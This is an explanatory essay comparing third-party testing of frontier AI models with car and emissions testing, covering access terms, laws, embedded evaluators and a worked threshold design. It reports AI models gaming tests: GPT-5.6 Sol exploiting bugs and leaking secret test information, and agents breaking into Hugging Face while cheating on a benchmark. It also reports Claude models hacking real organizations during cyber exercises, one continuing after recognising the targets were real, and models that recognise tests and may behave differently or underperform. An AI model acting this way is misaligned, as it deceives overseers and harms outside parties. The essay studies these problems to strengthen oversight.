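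IIHS did something similar in 2016. It ran a passenger-side crash test without warning manufacturers, published the results as provisional, and then gave them more than a year before passenger protection counted towards an award. This was fair to the companies, though some customers had already bought the weaker SUVs. It also worked without a legal penalty because carmakers wanted the award. A factory that pollutes more on unmonitored days has no customers checking its rating, so a surprise test there would need to be backed by a fine.

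## Who tests frontier AI models today, and on what terms?

IIHS can buy any car it wants to test from a dealer, but an outsider who wants to test an AI model before its release depends on the developer for access. Most testing of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, therefore happens inside the companies that build them.

### Developers set and judge their own thresholds

A large developer writes a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the level at which each one calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests its model, decides whether the model has reached any of those levels, and explains the decision in a system card, a document released with the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, for example, contains the company's own assessment of the model's capabilities.

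Self-certification goes further in AI than in the car industry. NHTSA writes the standards that American carmakers certify against, but an AI developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

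OpenAI's finding is easier to believe because it led to burdensome restrictions, although a "Critical" rating also makes the product look powerful. A developer would prefer to find that its model stayed below a threshold, so outsiders have more reason to check Anthropic's finding about Opus 5.5, though it may well be right.

### What outside testers get

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Testers normally get the version OpenAI intends to release, but they can also get an early version or one that answers harmful requests when the work requires it. Some can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

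OpenAI reviews and approves what testers publish, to protect confidential information and correct errors. Under the contract excerpts it has released, the output of an unreleased model is confidential, so a tester who finds a problem before release needs OpenAI's written permission to describe it.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under similar terms in June 2026. METR (2026) received the final version, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post reporting the results. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

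METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It can afford this because it has donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore relies on developers' goodwill for access to models but not for income.

Outside testers may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said the longest continuous pre-release access it had given an outsider was more than three weeks, and another said more than two.

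Two taxpayer-funded government bodies also test models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. No statute sets how long either body has access to a model or what it may publish.

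AISI has at least obtained models with safeguards off. According to OpenAI, AISI ran one set of cyber tests with internet access and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what a real attacker might achieve. OpenAI lists these tests among several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations. In another, models reached the internet even though the testing firm Irregular had meant to isolate its exercise from it. Such incidents give developers a legitimate reason to control who gets an unprotected model, in addition to their less legitimate interest in controlling what people find.

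### One model, several scores

Even a tester with full access has to make choices that can change the result. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests for its answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and had to decide how to score it. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three results:

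| How METR treated a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard rule but covered under either alternative.

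Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems natural because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case this standard rule underestimates its ability. Removing the attempts avoids assuming that the model could or couldn't do the task, but leaves little data on the longest tasks, of which METR already had few. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

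METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and other experts might dispute it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

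A model's test score also depends on the software around it, which OpenAI calls the harness. OpenAI says the harness affects how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses on the day the model launched. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

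Both scores are accurate. The foundation uses the standard-harness score for comparisons because that harness treats every company's model alike. The other score better reflects what Astra can do with its developer's help. A buyer choosing between models needs the lower score, but an official worried about dangerous capabilities should want the higher one, since an attacker will use whatever harness works best.

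### Checking a model and checking a company

Outside evaluators sometimes examine a developer's argument that its model is safe, or audit whether the company followed its own procedures, without running new tests on the model.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote a second version to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, and published both with an explanation of how they differed. In an earlier pilot review, METR saw both an unredacted draft of an internal Anthropic review and evidence behind a ruling on one of the company's thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions in a checklist but could not publish the answers, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on those points.

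This kind of review suits work that outsiders can't repeat. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organizations outside the large developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticize its methods. The company changed the final process in response and explained why it rejected some of the advice.

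A review of a developer's procedures can miss a dangerous model, much as Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process for the 737 MAX and still approved a dangerous design. But testing the model doesn't show whether the developer monitors it properly or acts on warnings. The two methods complement each other, but laws and pledges often don't specify which of them a company must commission.

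### What the law requires

| Measure | Date | What it provides | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since August 2, 2026 | The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint experts to do so | The model |
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025, voluntary | Signatories use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | The model |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 1, 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework | Procedures |
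| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Procedures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits of frontier developers | Procedures |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026, unenforceable | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | Either |

The European Commission's power comes closest to the EPA's confirmatory test. If a developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the EPA, which retests some vehicles at random every year, the Commission needs a reason to examine a particular model.

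The code of practice could lead to more regular testing, because a company that signs it promises outside evaluation of any model that poses a systemic risk. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. The company also chooses the evaluator.

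American state laws rely mostly on disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both California's act and the European code. It sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages risks, so a court or regulator could hold the company to it, but OpenAI wrote it itself. California's SB 813 concerns state recognition of private bodies that would verify AI systems, and the state's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors.

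President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. It sets no penalty, and each company can decide what counts as an independent auditor. But companies have cited it when announcing new arrangements with evaluators, so it may have had some effect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from such a system, but its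 point about timing is sound.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the break-in. Their three researchers were at first given two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, which may bias the magazine's criticism, but these details come from the investigators themselves.

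On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it mostly helps the company when a finding is merely embarrassing.

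Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

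Anthropic gives other evaluators weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. An open letter from evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture's staff may still do careful work, but the firm has more to lose from a critical report than METR does.

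OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organizations:

- Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
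- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so this is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its evaluators will have much less access than an employee. The six-week pilot starts in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it, although risks inside the company were a main reason for embedding evaluators. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment,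 though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI also restricts conversations with its employees. Apollo's team can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and none of the four organizations can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Information from employees is most useful when the documents don't contain it, for example when an engineer knows that a monitor often fails, but OpenAI's confirmation may then be the only way Apollo can publish it. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

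OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

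### Who controls each step

The table compares the main arrangements on the seven choices used earlier for cars and aircraft. For document reviews, the "unit" is the report or evidence being reviewed.

| Arrangement | Writes the test | Picks the unit | Supplies it | Runs the test | Pays | Sees the result | Decides after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, then the public through the system card | Developer |
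| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR | METR's donors, with free model access | METR and OpenAI, then the public after OpenAI's approval | OpenAI |
| AISI and CAISI tests | The institute | Developer and institute, by agreement | Developer | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute and developer, sometimes the public | Developer |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic makes the claims, METR asks the questions | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR | METR's donors | METR and Anthropic, then the public | Anthropic |
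| METR inside Anthropic | METR | METR, outside the excluded areas | Anthropic | METR | METR's donors, with office and hardware from Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, then the public, with redactions | Anthropic |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, with some tests from Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Both, a board committee, then the public for released models only | OpenAI |
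| European Commission evaluation | Commission | Commission | Developer | Commission or its experts | Commission | Commission, then the developer | Commission |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives an outsider more control than any other voluntary arrangement in the table, but Anthropic still decides how to respond to the results. Only the Commission could order a developer to act on a bad result.

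A developer that ignores its evaluators can still be sued. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to act on evaluators' warnings. But the risk of being sued could also make developers' lawyers more cautious about what outside evaluators may see and put in writing.

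## Which lessons from product testing hold for AI models?

An outside tester with full access to an AI model can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests, as Volkswagen's diesels did. AI researchers therefore worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Anthropic found such remarks in about 9 percent of transcripts from one test of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company reported a rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that awareness has fallen. Both may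 understate it, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Training a model to behave better can also make it more aware of its situation. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims). Covert behaviour became rarer in tests, but *The Evaluation Differential* reports that the models' situational awareness increased at the same time. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

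Li and colleagues instead showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

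This shows that models can often spot a test when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. In one study, adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models. Li and colleagues also warn that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of its capabilities.

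Even a model that recognises only some tests could badly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 percent of tests. The tester will see misbehaviour in 2 percent of tests, and a second tester using the same material will confirm that figure.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to behave differently under test, and investigators could look for it. An AI model, however, can learn to do this without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find. A law that banned only deliberate defeat devices would not cover such a model. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for any large difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in normal use, whatever caused it.

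Europe dealt with cars that could recognise a test by testing them on ordinary roads. AI testers can similarly use real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a technique in which researchers take one of these, delete the last answer and have another model write a new one. But the tester needs customers' conversations, and METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data. For now, the developer is usually the only party that could run such a test at scale.

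Researchers who can see inside a model can also identify internal signals linked to recognising a test, suppress them and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Several teams have shifted safety-related behaviour this way. The method requires access similar to the access to vehicle software that EU authorities can now demand, so outsiders who can only send the model questions can't use it.

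### The tested model and the released one

A developer usually makes many variants of a model before choosing one to release. The finished product also includes a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), filters that block some requests, and tools such as web search. Changing any of these can alter how the model behaves, so a test result for one variant may not apply to the finished product.

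On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few favoured companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the ranked variant was the one customers could use.

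Picking the best score inflates it even if the variants are identical. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points above its true level on average. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain was real. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same site, but they disclosed this and measured the effect by running private variants of their own.

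Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a few private variants, for example three at a time. A safety regulator would also need to make developers report every run, because a developer that wants to stay below a danger threshold would otherwise pick its lowest score rather than its highest.

AI models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because copies of a model file are identical while two cars of the same type always differ slightly. A tester therefore needs only one copy and some proof that it matches the product. The developer could provide this proof by registering the system prompt, the list of tools and a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

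But a developer can replace a model overnight, while a carmaker takes years to redesign a car. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes in between.

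An evaluator can also test the released product through an ordinary customer account, much as NHTSA buys cars from dealers. This catches companies that submit one version for testing and release another. But it reveals less about dangerous abilities, because the public version has its filters on, and it can't cover models that a company uses only internally. New York's state testing programme has this problem because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

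### Who pays and who grants access

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine US industries divide testing and auditing between government and private firms. Public bodies did more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, compliance was costly to verify and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did more where the tests were standard and there were many products, as with radio devices.

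The study concludes from this that governments should be directly involved in the most dangerous tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private evaluators under public supervision could handle simpler tests and most audits of company procedures. The study describes what governments chose and doesn't measure how well those choices worked. It also counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, although the FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees.

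Each way of funding an evaluator has its own weakness:

| Source of money | Example | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | AISI and CAISI | No fee from the developer to lose | Budget cuts, slow hiring and political pressure |
| A common pool | Factory audits in the Gujarat trial | A company can't punish a strict tester by withholding its fee | Somebody must assign and check the testers |
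| Donors | METR | No fee from the developer to lose | Donations can dry up |
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | Work can start without a new law or public budget | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next contract |

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company announced it would pay Accenture, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees. The Gujarat trial supports pooled funding only in combination with assigned auditors and back-checks.

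Money matters less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because the developer also controls access. A developer can refuse the next model even to an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators have worried that companies could shape reviews by restricting access and publication. A pool would not solve this unless the law also gave its evaluators a right of access.

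The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes a way to settle disputes over publication. The evaluator would control its conclusions, and the company could correct errors and point out dangerous details. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to remove, and the published version would explain the removals and record any serious disagreement. This seems better than leaving redactions to the company, provided the reviewer works quickly.

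Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. The lowest of their four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels technically out of reach for now. Some of its contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from more auditing. This is a reason for more caution about the paper's case for audits than about the limits it acknowledges.

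### Measuring without a physical unit

Two laboratories that disagree about a car's nitrogen oxide emissions can check their instruments against the same reference gas. AI evaluators have no such reference for a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. They choose tasks, decide what counts as success and hope that the tasks represent the real danger. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on one such choice.

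The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Even measurements of evaluation awareness have this problem. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested.

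A carmaker has to do something to get a low emissions reading, but an AI developer can get a low score for dangerous abilities by testing badly. An honest evaluator with too little time will also produce the low score the developer wants, much as cheap audits in Gujarat favoured the factories. A rule for AI tests therefore has to specify the tester's minimum effort, including working time, computing power and access to the developer's best harness.

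The small number of models makes the regulator's work easier. The EPA handles thousands of applications for vehicles and engines a year. If ten developers each released four major models a year, a regulator would have 40 to test. Stein and colleagues likewise argue that the industry's concentration may make public testing feasible. A regulator could test every major model and use random selection mainly to choose the tasks.

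Finding enough testers is harder. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, though they call this a rough approximation. METR has six people inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having none.

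Developers also have more to lose from a careless tester than carmakers do. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the core of the product. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and others later tried to reach its internal data through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had reached its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems. The vendor may not have been an evaluator, but an evaluator that runs a model on its own systems creates the same kind of risk.

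### Tests that harmed outsiders

Unlike a crash test, a test of an AI model can endanger people outside the laboratory, because the model may be able to act on the internet. Several models did so during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three organizations during exercises run with the testing firm Irregular.

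In the exercises, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real company's database | Recognised that the systems were real but continued |
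| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was a simulation |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything. One was a security company whose automatic scanner had installed the malicious package. The model obtained the company's passwords without targeting it.

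Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This conclusion favors the developer, though the false instructions support it. Anthropic cautions that three isolated cases can't show that newer models behave better. It was discussing an independent review with METR at the time.

In each case, the model treated real systems as part of a test. Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test, but evaluation awareness can also lead a model to do more harm because it wrongly thinks that nothing is real. This creates a conflict for testers, because realistic exercises are harder for a model to recognise, but models used to them may also have more trouble recognising the real world.

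Public testers have had similar trouble. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, the company now requires outside testers to isolate models that have reduced cyber safeguards, keep them off the internet by default, check the systems beforehand and watch the whole test. These conditions are reasonable, but a regulator should set them, because a developer could cite safety to exclude a tester it dislikes.

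### Objections to compulsory tests

*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. One objection is that audits would delay releases. A bill introduced in the US Congress in November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. If a developer released a new model every three months, a 60-day review would take up two-thirds of the time between releases.

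Under the bill, a developer could release the model if the government missed its review deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed. President Trump's June 2026 order instead provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days and states that it doesn't authorize mandatory approval. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private evaluators can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

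Another objection is that outside testing threatens secrecy, and the attacks on METR show that this has some basis. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to accountants, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and leave the weights there. That removes much of the risk of theft, but it makes the evaluator depend on the developer's equipment and staff.

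Some critics fear that compulsory tests would be bad ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most serious risks and protect companies more than people. Europe's old fuel consumption test did something similar by giving misleading figures official approval for years. The danger is greatest if the law specifies the test itself. A law could instead require testing and specify the range of abilities it covers, but let evaluators replace the tasks as they learn more. Companies would then be somewhat less certain about what they have to pass.

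### A worked design for a capability threshold

Suppose a law requires strict safeguards, such as access only for approved customers, for any model that can complete half of a defined class of cyberattack tasks. The regulator publishes the definition of the class and some example tasks, but keeps a large pool of other tasks secret. The numbers below are illustrative.

The developer tests the model with its filters off, using its best harness. It reports every run and registers the model's fingerprint, system prompt and tools.

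**Random confirmatory test.** After the developer has filed its results, an assigned evaluator gives every major model 100 tasks drawn at random from the secret pool. A lottery selects a quarter of the models for a deeper test, and the regulator can add any model that looks suspicious. The deeper test lasts several weeks, and evaluators can examine the model's internals and retrain it. Evaluators are paid from a common fund and work in an isolated system on the developer's premises.

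A test of 100 tasks gives an imprecise result, so the regulator requires the safeguards for any model that completes more than 40. A model that can do half of all such tasks would score 40 or less about 3 percent of the time, and one that can do 30 percent would score above 40 about 1 percent of the time. But a model that can do 40 percent would score above 40 almost half the time, so some developers would have to apply the safeguards unnecessarily. Lighter duties starting at a lower score would reduce developers' incentive to stop just below the 40-task threshold.

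A developer can appeal and have a different evaluator run 100 new tasks. The regulator then combines both sets of results. If it accepted the better result instead, a model at the 50 percent level would have nearly a 6 percent chance of escaping, compared with about 0.3 percent when the results are combined.

After release, evaluators use ordinary customer accounts to check that the product matches the registered model, and they inspect the developer's records without notice. New weights or more powerful tools trigger another test. These checks come too late for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies, so such models should always have the deeper test before release.

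**Stated consequence.** If the confirmatory score is above the threshold, the safeguards apply at once, even during an appeal. If the developer reported a score that was far too low but hid nothing, all its models get the deeper test for the next two years at its expense. If it hid runs or switched models, it also pays a fine.

The earlier deterrence inequality gives the size of the fine. Suppose that a developer gains $200 million by hiding a dangerous result, that the 100-task test exposes this 30 percent of the time and the deeper test 80 percent of the time, and that later checks catch half of the cases that testing misses.

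| Checks in place | Chance of discovery | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's test only | 0% | No fine is enough |
| 100-task test for every model | 30% | $667 million |
| Deeper test for a random quarter as well | 42.5% | $471 million |
| Checks after release as well | 71% | $281 million |

The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover would be at least as large as the last of these fines for any developer with turnover above about $9.4 billion. A smaller developer would need more frequent checks or a different penalty, such as a ban on releasing new models.

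The detection rates are the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody knows how often evaluators miss a dangerous model. A regulator could estimate these rates with a version of Gujarat's back-checks. Researchers already train models with known hidden behaviours to study evaluation awareness. The regulator could add some of these models to the evaluators' ordinary work without telling them, and count how many they catch.
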